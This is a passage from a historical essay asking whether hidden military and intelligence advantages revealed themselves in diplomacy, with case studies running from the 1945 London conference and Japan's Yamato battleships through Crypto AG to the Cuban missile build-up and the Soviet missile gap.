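Most of this dispute is about why the United States bombed Japan, which is a separate question from how it bargained at Potsdam. Truman could have bombed Japan purely to end the war and still have felt bolder with Stalin, or he could have hoped to intimidate Stalin and found no good way to do it. Stimson's diary is strong evidence that the report made Truman more confident, but there is little sign in the minutes that it changed his demands.

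### London, where everyone knew about the bomb

The United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb on 6 August and bombed Nagasaki three days later. When the Allied foreign ministers met in London on 11 September, the American lead was public knowledge. In the simple bargaining model, a known lead should shift the terms in its owner's favour.

Byrnes seems to have thought the bomb gave the United States a significant advantage over the Soviet Union in negotiations. Historians cite Davies's diary for 29 July as evidence of this. Davies disagreed with him. Time's *International* reported that Byrnes criticised loose talk about giving away the secret of the bomb just before he left for London.

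Byrnes did not get what he wanted. The United States and Britain refused to discuss peace treaties with Romania and Bulgaria until those countries had more democratic governments. Molotov rejected this condition and also asked for control of Tripolitania, a former Italian colony in Libya, and for a Soviet share in running occupied Japan. The meeting ended in early October without even a final statement.

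Pechatnov (1999), in *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…*, used the telegrams between Stalin and Molotov to show the Soviet side. Stalin, on holiday by the Black Sea, sent Molotov instructions, sometimes more than once a day. On 12 September he told Molotov to make no concessions on Romania. On 27 September he demanded "complete adamancy", and added that if the conference failed, the failure would be Byrnes's.

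Molotov could be playful as well as stubborn. Stalin suspected that the Americans wanted to keep the Soviet Union out of Japan because they had seized a billion dollars or more of Japanese gold. When Molotov raised the rumour, Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, said that gold did not interest him and the Americans had plenty. Molotov replied that the more gold you have, the more you like it. Byrnes asked whether he really thought the Americans had put the gold in a sack and shipped it home, and Molotov said he had not mentioned a sack.

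Pechatnov argues that Stalin thought extra toughness was the best way to reduce the value of the American "atomic ace". The historian David Holloway similarly argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* that Soviet leaders feared concessions would make them look intimidated and so invite more pressure. If that is right, the American lead made the weaker side bargain harder. A demonstration of strength can have this effect when the rival cares about its reputation and does not expect the weapon to be used against it.

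Stalin's firmness has other explanations, however. He regarded Soviet control of eastern Europe as vital, and his army was already there. He also expected American troops to leave Europe soon. Time reported that the Russians knew the United States and Britain were under heavy public pressure to bring their armies home, and that nobody could keep the atomic secret forever.

In the telegrams that Pechatnov quotes from the London talks, Stalin justifies his firmness by citing Romania, Japan and the rules of the conference, and does not mention the bomb. The claim that he was trying to devalue the bomb is therefore an inference from his behaviour. It is plausible, but the telegrams cannot show how much he would have conceded if the bomb had never existed.

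The Western ministers found Soviet behaviour hard to interpret too. Molotov had agreed at the start to let France and China join the discussion of all the peace treaties. On 22 September he suddenly announced that this had been a mistake and refused to go on discussing treaties until the others corrected it. Byrnes thought Molotov was using procedure as an excuse to break up the conference because he could not get his way.

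Stalin had rebuked Molotov the day before for breaking the rules agreed at Potsdam, and he seems to have cared about those rules. He preferred dealing with two Western powers to facing four possible opponents. Pechatnov allows that Stalin may have hidden another motive even from Molotov. Still, Molotov was nervous and was at least partly correcting his own error when he made the move that Byrnes took for a negotiating trick.

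Despite the bomb, the Americans did not seem confident to Molotov. When Truman sent Stalin an urgent message asking him to let the talks continue, Molotov told Stalin that it smacked "a bit of panic". Byrnes later called the meeting a test of strength and claimed that American firmness had forced the Soviet leaders to reconsider, but Stalin had told Molotov to take it easy because only the Allies would lose anything.

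## Which other secret advantages showed in negotiations, and which did not?

Stalin learned about the atomic bomb from spies. In five other cases, rivals usually had less information about the other side's secret. The secrets were oversized battleships, missiles in Cuba, two codebreaking operations and a germ weapons programme.

### Japan's giant battleships

In the Washington naval treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American or British one, with no ship above 35,000 tons. By 1934 it wanted to leave the treaty. Early that year, the Japanese foreign minister told parliament he doubted that limiting navies by ratios was rational, as the American ambassador Grew reported in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*.

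In December Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty at the end of 1936. According to document headings from the Office of the Historian, it then withdrew from a naval conference in London, refused to limit the size of battleship guns, and rejected proposals to exchange information about construction.

Meanwhile, Japanese designers were working on the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built. According to an account released by the Defense Department, construction of the 68,000-ton ship began in 1937 in the utmost secrecy. The Japanese navy also hid the size of the guns, labelling them 40 cm when they were 46 cm (about 18 inches), according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons.

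Japan became less cooperative, but it is hard to say whether the secret changed its diplomacy, because the desire to leave the treaty and the plan for the ships developed together. Some of what its officials said would have misled a listener. In 1934, according to a State Department telegram, the Japanese said they hoped for some limit on the size of future ships. In December 1936 the British thought Japan might give a "semi-official" assurance that it had no plans for guns above 14 inches.

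The same month, Japan's navy minister said the new building programme did not aim to match other navies in numbers. He also complained, as Grew reported from the Japanese press, that the latest naval agreement did not require countries to disclose their entire defence plans to one another.

Japan's modest demand for warship numbers was consistent with a secret lead in quality, although such a demand might also suggest weakness. According to NavWeaps, which relies on the historian John Prados, the American naval attaché in Tokyo had obtained the navy minister's secret testimony to parliament. The minister said that freedom to design new kinds of warship would give Japan an advantage that removed the need for numerical equality. But Japan was also much poorer than the United States, which is reason enough not to ask for an equal fleet.

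### What Japan's refusal conveyed

By early 1938 newspapers were reporting that Japan was building battleships of 42,000 or 43,000 tons. On 3 February a Japanese navy spokesman, Admiral Noda, called the rumour groundless, according to *Naval Race* in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past.

Two days later Britain, France and the United States asked Japan directly. In their request, reproduced by ibiblio, they warned that without explicit assurances from Japan the reports "must be deemed to be authentic". The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told parliament that the three countries would otherwise resume their freedom to build what they liked (Hansard, 1938).

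On 12 February Japan refused to give the assurances. By Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning, the refusal would count against Japan, which would have lost little by giving them if its ships were within the limit. At about the same time, as the Evening Star reported in *Japan's Naval Policy* (1938), Noda said that countries with smaller resources needed greater secrecy because they had more need to build "special classes of warships", which in hindsight comes close to admitting that Japan was building such ships.

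However, the refusal was weaker evidence than it seems, because Japan might have refused even if its battleships had been ordinary. It had rejected naval limits in principle, and giving an assurance would have meant accepting one. According to Papers Past's *Details Refused*, American experts complained that the refusal's language was practically identical to what the Japanese delegation had used in London two years earlier.

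Suppose that a Japan with oversized ships was certain to refuse, and that a Japan without them would have refused 80% of the time. An analyst who began with a 50% estimate that the ships were oversized should then have raised it only to about 56%. (The percentages are invented, but some figure like 80% seems reasonable for a government that had been refusing similar requests since 1936.)

In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, a telegram of 8 March, the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull (1938), wrote that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a ship above the limit. He thought Japan's refusal to give information affected American security anyway. In a later draft, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he proposed saying that the refusal "leaves no alternative" but to accept the reports.

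The refusal gave the three governments a justification for building larger battleships as well as a clue that Japan was already building them. A government that wants such ships has a motive to believe that its rival is building them. Noda accused other countries of looking for a pretext to build, and the United States did seem ready to build bigger ships whatever Britain and France decided.

The three countries signed an agreement on 30 June 1938. Papers Past's *New Battleships* reported that the United States could build up to 45,000 tons, Britain would stop at 42,000, and France would keep to 35,000 if the other European powers except Britain did the same. All three kept to 16-inch guns.

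### Right about the ships, wrong about their size

Those limits do not measure what the three governments believed about Japan. According to a State Department telegram, the American figure came from a study of American needs. Washington had at first wanted no limit. Kennedy, in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State*, reported that Britain and France had pressed for one because they thought even a high limit was better than none.

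Reports from the naval attachés in Tokyo are a better guide. According to NavWeaps, the American attaché reported in January 1938 that Japan was building two battleships "of considerably greater tonnage than 35,000 tons". The British, French and German attachés thought the ships would displace 45,000 tons. The Italian attaché estimated 46,000 tons, perhaps rising to 50,000, and the Soviet attaché thought they would barely exceed the old 35,000-ton limit.

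If the *Yamato* displaced 68,000 tons, it exceeded the old 35,000-ton limit by 33,000 tons, and most of these attachés had detected about a third of that excess. Most also expected the ship to carry 16-inch guns.

The estimates may have been low partly because navies judged what was likely by what they could use themselves. American battleships, unlike Japanese ones, had to fit through the Panama Canal. Papers Past's *Strong Cruisers* reported that this limited useful American ships to between 38,000 and 40,000 tons.

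Later American estimates were even less accurate. In October 1942 the US Office of Naval Intelligence put the ships at 35,000 tons. In February 1944 a reconnaissance aircraft photographed one of them, and ship designers calculated that it must displace at least 60,000 tons to carry nine 18-inch guns. They then argued that such a ship would be impractical. That August the office's weekly bulletin still listed them at 40,000 tons.

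Japan's diplomacy helped to reveal that it was building oversized ships. Japan largely succeeded in hiding how large they were, and its diplomacy could hardly have revealed this, because a refusal to answer looks the same whether the true figure is 43,000 tons or 68,000.

### Khrushchev boasts to a visitor

In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba secretly. The CIA's post-mortem, *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba* (1964), calculated that even 40 launchers there would increase the Soviet Union's ability to hit the United States with strategic missiles by more than 60%. Even with this hidden improvement, the Soviet Union would still have been behind overall.

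CIA analysts thought Khrushchev hoped to use the missiles in bargaining, most immediately over Berlin. He wanted the Western powers to leave West Berlin, and could either threaten them with the missiles or offer to trade the missiles away.

On 6 September, while the build-up was under way, Khrushchev met Stewart Udall, the US secretary of the interior, at his resort on the Black Sea. According to *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001), he told Udall that he would give President Kennedy a choice between going to war and signing a peace treaty that ended Western rights in Berlin. He said it had been a long time since the Americans could spank the Soviets like a little boy, and "now we can swat your ass". He also said the two countries were equally strong.

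He also promised to do nothing about Berlin until November, out of respect for Kennedy, who faced congressional elections that month. According to the CIA's reconstruction, the missile programme was probably meant to be ready around mid-November.

An observer who knew about the missiles would have found this date very interesting. Without that knowledge, the elections explained it completely.

Khrushchev's manner was also a weak clue, because he had been talking like this for years. He issued his first six-month ultimatum over Berlin in 1958. The Wilson Center's *Conversation of Cde. N. S. Khrushchev and acting United Nations Secretary General* (1962) records him telling U Thant on 28 August 1962 that he would sign a separate treaty with East Germany if the West did not meet his conditions. The conversation with Udall would have been a much stronger signal if Khrushchev had always been polite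 before it.

### Kennedy's experts notice that something does not fit

On 29 September Kennedy discussed Khrushchev with Charles Bohlen and Llewellyn Thompson, both former ambassadors to Moscow. Kennedy recorded the conversation, and Naftali and Zelikow published the transcript. The transcript is an unusually direct record of people trying to explain a rival's posture while he was keeping a secret.

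Kennedy wanted to know why Khrushchev kept telling visitors that the Americans would not fight. Bohlen thought that Khrushchev believed it, because the Soviet Union had every military advantage around Berlin and Western publics feared nuclear war. Thompson suggested that Khrushchev might be preparing for talks, or might even want a strong American reply that he could use as a reason to ease his policy.

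Kennedy also asked why the Soviets were arming Cuba "in this massive way". He saw that this made a deal over Berlin much harder for him, and he thought Khrushchev must realise that. Bohlen replied that American public opinion was probably "a complete blank page" in Khrushchev's mind. Bohlen and Thompson attributed the build-up to Castro's fear of an invasion and to Khrushchev's need to look militant, since China was accusing him of timidity.

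These explanations were sensible, and some were probably partly true. Bohlen then came closer to the right one. He remarked that the Americans now estimated the balance of forces to be heavily in their favour, and that Soviet policy did not fit that estimate. The policy would be much easier to understand, he said, if Soviet leaders thought they were equal or ahead. He wondered whether they were still relying on their own boasts from the 1950s.

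Bohlen made part of the inference that Fearon had looked for, from a rival's firmness to its strength. He noticed that the Soviets were firmer than their strength justified, but he thought they were making a mistake. Khrushchev may instead have expected the balance to improve very soon, as Soviet crews were already preparing missile sites in Cuba when Bohlen spoke.

Bohlen was reasonable to put weight on the American estimate, which was correct about the forces in the Soviet Union. A government with good intelligence about its rival should be reluctant to discard it because of a rude conversation. But the more a government trusts its intelligence, the more readily it will explain a rival's strange posture by psychology or politics.

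In the same conversation, Kennedy asked why the Soviets would not accept a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere alone. Bohlen thought they might fear that the Americans had "some tricks or scientific gimmick" that would give them an advantage.

### The estimate of 19 September

The CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), an estimate dated 19 September, set out the main American judgement about Cuba, which did not rest on Khrushchev's tone. It concluded that the arms were mainly there to protect Castro's government. It acknowledged that the Soviet Union would gain a considerable military advantage from putting medium-range missiles in Cuba, but judged a submarine base more likely and said that either step would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date".

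The analysts argued that the Soviet Union had never taken such a risk before. Forecasting from past behaviour often works well, but it works badly when a government has just decided to do something new. If the analysts had given Khrushchev's threats more weight, they might have asked whether he was becoming more willing to take risks. They might equally have concluded that he was blustering again.

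Khrushchev also worked to mislead the Americans. Kennedy warned publicly on 4 September that he would not accept offensive weapons in Cuba. According to the CIA's 1964 study, this warning made Khrushchev less confident that the Americans would acquiesce and gave him more reason to delay discovery. On 6 September, the day he boasted to Udall, his ambassador in Washington assured the Americans that Soviet actions in Cuba were defensive. The Soviet government repeated the point in an elaborate statement on 11 September.

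Khrushchev lied about Cuba but kept pressing over Berlin. Unlike a state in Slantchev's model, he did not feign weakness in general. An observer who studied only Cuba would have formed a very different impression from one who studied only Berlin.

John McCone, the director of the CIA, did suspect missiles. On 16 September he cabled his deputy from his honeymoon in France. According to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis September 1962*, he wanted the agency to consider that the Soviets might bring in missiles that it could not detect "if Cuban defenses deny overflight". He based his suspicion on equipment, which is harder to fake than a mood. Anti-aircraft missiles had already arrived, and he was worried about what they might be there to protect.

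An American U-2 aircraft photographed the missile sites on 14 October. Naftali and Zelikow describe how Kennedy's advisers discussed Khrushchev's intentions three days later. Thompson now argued that Khrushchev wanted a showdown over Berlin and thought the missiles had strengthened his position for one. George Ball, the under secretary of state, doubted that the Soviet leaders really understood what they had done.

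So even after the photographs, informed people disagreed about how the missiles were connected with the posture. Thompson had not inferred from Khrushchev's threats that the missiles were there. He interpreted the threats differently than he had in September because he now knew about the missiles, although Khrushchev had been saying much the same things throughout.

Sherman Kent, who had been in charge of the estimate, later defended the way his office had worked. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, he argued that analysts judging a similar situation from similar evidence would be "susceptible to the same sort of misjudgment".

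### Reading Japan's instructions in 1921

A secret advantage can also be knowledge of the other side's negotiating limits. The United States had this advantage over Japan at the Washington Naval Conference, which produced a treaty that Japan later abandoned.

The Washington Naval Conference opened on 12 November 1921. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, proposed that Japan should have 6 tons of battleships for every 10 tons held by the United States or Britain. Japan asked for 7. A secret codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley helped Hughes by reading telegrams between Tokyo and the Japanese delegation.

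On 28 November Tokyo told its delegates to avoid a clash with the United States. If necessary, they were to fall back to 6.5, and then to 6 if they got some restriction on military bases in the Pacific. The American delegation held to its ratio, and in December Japan accepted 6. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen most of their fortifications in the western Pacific, and Japan kept a new battleship that Hughes had wanted it to scrap.

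The one-offer example shows how much such knowledge helps B. If B thinks A is equally likely to be weak or strong, it offers 0.3, gets 0.4 on average and goes to war half the time. If B can read A's instructions, it offers 0.3 to a weak A and 0.7 to a strong one. B then gets 0.5 on average and never goes to war, but an outsider sees only that it makes well-judged offers.

The gain in Washington was small in tonnage. The treaty allowed the United States 525,000 tons of battleships and Japan 315,000. Japan would have had about 26,000 tons more at a ratio of 6.5, less than one large battleship, and 52,500 tons more at a ratio of 7.

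It is also unclear how far the telegrams changed what the Americans did. Hughes made his proposal in public more than two weeks before Tokyo sent the crucial instructions, and he might have held to it without them. Yardley gave his office a great deal of credit and compared the talks to a poker game in which one player can see the other's hidden card, but he was selling a book and had a financial reason to exaggerate.

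Hughes's demand never changed, so Japan had no shift in posture to notice. His firmness also had an obvious explanation, that the United States was rich enough to outbuild Japan. This was only partly right, because Congress would probably never have paid for the whole fleet that the US Navy had planned. Without a treaty, Japan might well have ended up with more than three-fifths of American strength. A Japanese delegate who inferred from Hughes's confidence that the Americans were ready for an arms race would have overestimated their resolve.

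Japan learned the truth in 1931, when Yardley described the episode in *The American Black Chamber*, two years after his office closed. The news caused an outcry. Many Japanese naval officers had resented the ratio from the beginning, and they now knew how the Americans had got it.

### Crypto AG and Camp David

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly bought it. They had weaknesses put into many of its machines so American and German codebreakers could read messages the customers thought were safe. Germany sold its share in the 1990s, and the CIA kept control until 2018. The *Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the full story in February 2020, drawing on an internal CIA history.

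In September 1978 President Jimmy Carter brought the leaders of Egypt and Israel to Camp David for 13 days of peace talks. Egypt was a customer of Crypto AG, and according to the *Post*, American codebreakers were reading the messages President Anwar Sadat sent home to Cairo.

Carter was a mediator, so he did not need to demand anything for himself. Intercepts of what Sadat was telling Cairo could have helped him choose proposals that Sadat might accept. A mediator who does this well will seem perceptive or well prepared, and Carter had prepared thoroughly. No public evidence shows how much the intercepts affected his proposals, and nothing suggests that the Egyptians guessed from his behaviour that he was reading them.

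Some customers did become suspicious, but for other reasons. After losing the Falklands War to Britain in 1982, Argentina suspected that its enemies had read its messages. It kept using its main machines after the company sent an expert to Buenos Aires, who blamed an outdated voice scrambler and said the main machines were unbreakable.

In 1986 President Ronald Reagan announced that the United States had precise evidence of Libya's part in bombing a Berlin nightclub, and referred to messages between Tripoli and its embassy. This alarmed Iran, which used the same company's machines. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Buehler, who knew nothing about the secret, and held him for nine months. Several countries suspended their contracts when Buehler's story came out, but according to the CIA history Iran soon resumed buying.

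Reagan's speech revealed more about the American advantage than years of diplomacy had, because he described the content of particular messages. Skilful bargaining has many possible causes, but few people could have known what Tripoli had told its embassy. Even then, customers who suspected that the machines were compromised found it hard to be sure, and replacing the machines would have been expensive and embarrassing.

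The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines. They rightly distrusted the company because of its ties to the West, and they did not need to interpret anyone's behaviour in negotiations to reach that conclusion.

### A weapon that its owner could not mention

In 1972 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a convention banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian laboratories. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, so the Soviet Union had a large lead.

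The lead was almost useless in bargaining. The Soviet Union could not threaten anyone with the weapons, or trade them for a concession, without admitting that it had broken the convention. It had no reason to increase its demands, and a strong incentive to keep acting as though it had complied. Very few Soviet diplomats would have needed to know about the violation.

An observer might have looked instead at the Soviet attitude to inspections. The convention did not provide for them, and the Soviet Union was in no hurry to add any. But Soviet negotiators had also resisted foreign inspectors for decades in talks about nuclear weapons, so an observer could learn less from each new refusal, as with Japan in 1938.

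The West did notice an accident at a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk, where anthrax escaped in April 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Émigrés' reports reached the West, and in 1980 the United States asked for an explanation. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, but some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

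The argument continued until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat laboratory, defected to Britain. He described a programme much larger than Western governments had imagined. Britain and the United States then privately confronted Mikhail Gorbachev. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

### What gave the secrets away

| Secret | What exposed it | Time until exposure |
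|---|---|---|
| True size of Japan's battleships | Wartime photographs and prisoners | About 10 years |
| Soviet missiles in Cuba | Aerial photographs | A few months |
| American reading of Japanese telegrams | The codebreaker's own book | About 10 years |
| Control of Crypto AG | Leak of an internal history | About 50 years |
| Soviet biological weapons | A defector | About 17 years |

Negotiating behaviour did not expose any of these secrets by itself. It came closest in 1938, when Japan's refusal to answer a question helped lead the three governments to base policy on a suspicion. Three things made this possible. The attachés in Tokyo already suspected that Japan was building oversized ships, so the governments knew what to ask. They asked a specific question that a country not building such ships could have answered without giving up much. They also said in advance how they would interpret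 silence.

In September 1962 the American government had no such question to put to Khrushchev. When Kennedy warned him about offensive weapons, Khrushchev answered with false assurances. Japan could have done the same, and Noda had denied the reports two days before the formal request arrived. If the Japanese government had repeated his denial, Hull would have had a harder time making his case.

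Codebreaking left the least trace in negotiations. Reading the other side's messages does not make a state better at fighting, so unlike a secret weapon, it gives the state no new reason to refuse a deal. It lets the state push its demands almost to the point where the other side would walk out, so the talks tend to end in agreement, and observers rarely investigate agreements.

It may also matter whether the owner can eventually use the advantage openly. Khrushchev planned to reveal his missiles, or at least expected the Americans to find them, which may explain some of his confidence about November. The Soviet Union could never reveal its biological weapons, and no comparable change in its diplomacy stands out. This contrast fits the theory, but one case of each kind is only weak evidence.

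### The cases nobody can count

Historians can only study a secret advantage once somebody has exposed it. China's march into Korea became known because the army attacked, and American submarine tracking became known because a spy ring sold the secret. If an advantage never came out, the negotiations its owner conducted while holding it look ordinary to historians.

Historians can badly overestimate how often hidden leads show in bargaining if the leads that showed were also more likely to be exposed later. Suppose that states have held 100 hidden leads and that 20 of them showed in bargaining. Suspicious rivals eventually exposed 15 of those 20, but only 20 of the other 80 became known. Historians would then know of 35 leads, of which 15, or 43%, had shown in bargaining, while the true rate was 20%.

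The bias can also go the other way. The known cases would make detection look rarer than it is if most of them involved owners who were too careful to reveal anything and were exposed by chance, through a defector or a memoir. There is no way to measure which effect is larger, and five cases chosen because they are well documented cannot be used to estimate the rate of detection.

Secrecy also makes the comparison group unreliable. To learn whether states with a hidden lead bargain differently, a researcher needs negotiations in which nobody had one. A careful historian might have put Camp David in that group until its secret came out in 2020. The Washington Naval Conference would have seemed to be a simple case of a rich country getting its way until its own secret came out in 1931. Some negotiations that would go in the group today probably also involved a hidden lead that has not been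 disclosed.

Hindsight creates a different problem, because people who know the secret see signs of it in many earlier events. The CIA's analysts, looking back on 1962, suggested that the Soviet Union may have encouraged Indonesia to use Soviet weapons and crews against West New Guinea partly to test American reactions before going ahead in Cuba. They may be right, but nobody who heard about Indonesia that summer would have thought of missiles in Cuba, and if there had been no missiles, people would have explained the same event differently.

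Khrushchev's promise to wait until November and Noda's remark about special classes of warship have the same weakness as evidence. To weigh them fairly, a historian would have to collect all the other odd dates and evasive remarks in the diplomatic record and find out how many had a secret behind them.

Judgements written down before the exposure are safer evidence than those recorded afterwards. The attachés' reports of January 1938 and the mistaken estimate of 19 September 1962 are evidence of what observers could infer at the time. But people remember even these judgements selectively. McCone's cable from France is famous because he was right, while hardly anyone remembers the reports from Cuban refugees, who had been describing Soviet missiles on the island since before there were any.

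## When did tough bargaining suggest strength that was not there?

The refugees who reported Soviet missiles in Cuba before any had arrived overestimated a rival, and governments with much better information have made the same mistake. In 1935 Hitler told British ministers that his air force had caught up with theirs. Between 1957 and 1961 Khrushchev's boasts helped persuade Americans that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles. In 2002 and 2003 the United States and Britain took Iraq's evasiveness as a sign that it was hiding chemical and biological weapons.

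### Hitler claims parity in the air

In March 1935 the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, went to Berlin with his colleague Anthony Eden to discuss limits on armaments. Simon asked Hitler how strong the German air force was. According to Eden's later account, reproduced by the military history site Weapons and Warfare, Hitler hesitated, then said that Germany had reached parity with Britain. Eden heard no triumph in his voice and felt "grim foreboding".

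The hesitation could have come from reluctance to reveal a secret or from the need to make up a number. Eden took the answer seriously at the time, by his own account.

The claim was false, according to another article from Weapons and Warfare. Germany had plenty of aircraft, but many were trainers, or transports adapted to carry bombs. Hitler also said that Germany would soon equal the French air force in Europe and North Africa, which meant up to 2,000 aircraft. That forecast was accurate, and the head of the Royal Air Force (RAF) had predicted the same number nine months earlier.

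"Parity" was also too vague to check. Simon told the House of Commons on 3 April that Hitler had spoken only "in general terms" (Hansard, 1935). Hitler apparently meant parity with the RAF squadrons based in Britain, but he could have been counting first-line aircraft or all aircraft. When Earl Winterton complained in Parliament that Hitler's figures and the government's differed completely, the air minister's deputy, Sir Philip Sassoon, replied that accurate figures were very difficult to get. He added that first-line strength was only one factor (Hansard, *Great Britain and Germany Air Strength*).

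British officials did not simply believe Hitler's claim, and their own estimates of German air strength were usually closer to the truth than the figures in newspapers or backbenchers' speeches. But the claim was politically damaging, because in March 1934 the government had promised that Britain would not be inferior in the air to any country within striking distance. Churchill quoted the promise back at ministers on 2 May 1935, in a speech published by the International Churchill Society (1935).

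That month the government announced a two-year expansion of the RAF. Sassoon told Parliament in December that the RAF's first-line strength had risen from 1,015 aircraft to about 1,180, though some of the new units were still incomplete (Hansard).

In Slantchev's model, a strong state feigns weakness so that its rival will not arm. Hitler instead exaggerated his strength, and Britain armed, partly because of his claim and partly because Churchill and others had been demanding more aircraft for years. Britain overestimated how strong Germany already was, but it was right to arm against Germany's future strength because Germany went on building quickly.

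### Where the missile gap came from

The American overestimates began with bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, Soviet pilots apparently flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the stand in different formations. According to CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, this made them look like at least 20 aircraft, from which analysts could infer a fleet of up to 40. By 1956 the official American estimate was that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range bombers within a few years, but it built fewer than 100 Bisons.

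Economists at the CIA found the error by looking at tail numbers. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, reprint an account by the journalist Fred Kaplan. The numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was therefore making bombers in batches of five, and the US Air Force had assumed batches of ten. (Kaplan notes that nobody has confirmed the story about the same aircraft flying past twice.)

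Soviet leaders soon made threats with missiles too. During the Suez crisis of 1956 they threatened Britain, although one of their missiles could not reach England and the one that could had not yet flown. An American intelligence veteran, who recounts this in an article released by the Defense Department, says an RAF officer told him that Britain had called two squadrons home from the Mediterranean because of the threat.

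In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That November, American analysts estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962. Kaplan argues that there was no solid evidence for this figure, and that Air Force intelligence had essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number.

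The idea of a gap spread quickly. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, Kennedy warned that the most dangerous years would be 1960 to 1964. Time's *The Coming Missile Gap* forecast that by mid-1963 the Soviet Union would have 400 to 500 missiles and the United States 200 to 250.

### Khrushchev's boast and the real number

In February 1959, three months into his first six-month ultimatum over Berlin, Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs. According to an internal CIA history in Bird and Bird's collection, a CIA paper in June 1959 accepted mass production as a fact.

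Khrushchev's missile claims did not get him what he wanted in Berlin. American officials believed them but still refused to give way. NATO held together, and his deadline passed.

A leader who feels threatened can be as demanding as one who feels strong, and Khrushchev may have put pressure on Berlin because he felt threatened. George and Smoke (1974), in *The Berlin Deadline Crisis, 1958-1959*, point out that NATO was about to station nuclear-armed missiles on German territory for the first time.

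The table compares the American projections with the number of launchers that analysts later concluded the Soviet Union had.

| | Main estimate of late 1959 | US Air Force, late 1959 | Main estimate of June 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 91 |

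The first Soviet ICBM was a good rocket but a poor weapon, because it was enormous, depended on railways, and could not stay fuelled for long. Soviet leaders decided to deploy very few and wait for a better model. The Americans did not know this, and took the continued testing of the first missile as a sign that the Soviets would deploy large numbers of them.

The first American ICBM was operational by September 1959, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, some months before the first Soviet one went on duty.

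### Was Soviet caution evidence against a missile lead?

Someone who doubted the missile gap in 1959 could have asked why Khrushchev let his Berlin deadline pass if the Soviet Union was about to become far stronger than the United States.

The best-known sceptics inside the government based their argument on launch sites and missile tests, and did not mention Khrushchev's retreat over Berlin. In the CIA's June 1961 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, the intelligence chiefs of the US Army and Navy dissented and put the Soviet force at only "a few" launchers. They argued that launch sites for such a huge missile would be hard to hide, and that an intensive search had not found even a probable one. A prototype site had appeared at the test range only in 1960, and only six of the ten missiles test-launched in early 1961 had reached the target area.

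Khrushchev's avoidance of war was weak evidence that he had no missile lead. A Soviet Union with hundreds of missiles would probably have been cautious too, because American bombers could still have destroyed it. Kennedy himself said in his 1958 speech that the United States would keep enough nuclear weapons for the "virtual annihilation" of the Soviet Union throughout the gap. An undated essay in the CIA's files, *Some Animadversions Regarding the Matter of the "Missile Gap"*, accepted that the Soviet Union would soon have many more ICBMs, but said people were too sure about the consequences.

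The timing also weakens the argument. Even the Air Force expected the Soviets to have only about ten launchers in January 1960, so backing down in the spring of 1959 was consistent with a plan to press harder once the missiles were ready.

In June 1961 Khrushchev pressed harder, setting a new deadline for Berlin when he had just four launchers. The conclusions of that month's CIA estimate describe him as "deeply impressed" by what he saw as a major improvement in his strategic position. An observer who had correctly inferred weakness from his caution in 1959 would, by the same reasoning, have overestimated his strength in 1961.

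*Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965) later compared what Soviet leaders had threatened to do with what they could have done. That comparison is a better test of a bluff than caution alone, but it requires knowing the real strength of the Soviet forces, which is what American analysts were trying to find out.

### How the missile bluff ended

Air Force intelligence drew the opposite conclusion from the missing launch sites. In June 1961 it put the Soviet force at 120 launchers or more, arguing that the United States had searched too little of the Soviet Union to find most of them. It also took Soviet secrecy as a sign of how much the missiles mattered. On this reasoning, neither photographs without launch sites nor Soviet secrecy could count as evidence against a large force.

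The Air Force also had an interest in a high estimate, since a large Soviet force would justify a large American one. The Army and Navy competed with it for money, so they had an interest in a low estimate. They turned out to be nearly right, but that does not prove their motives were purer.

The first successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights over the country. Analysts still needed more time to settle the missile question, because they had to show that there were no missiles across an enormous area. Day's *Of myths and missiles* dates the definitive proof to a satellite mission in late 1961.

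Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel spying for Britain and the United States, told his contacts in the spring of 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. The June estimate included a similar secret report in a footnote, but analysts were not yet ready to rely on it. In that report, Soviet officers dismissed as "idle talk" the suggestion that they had hundreds of missiles.

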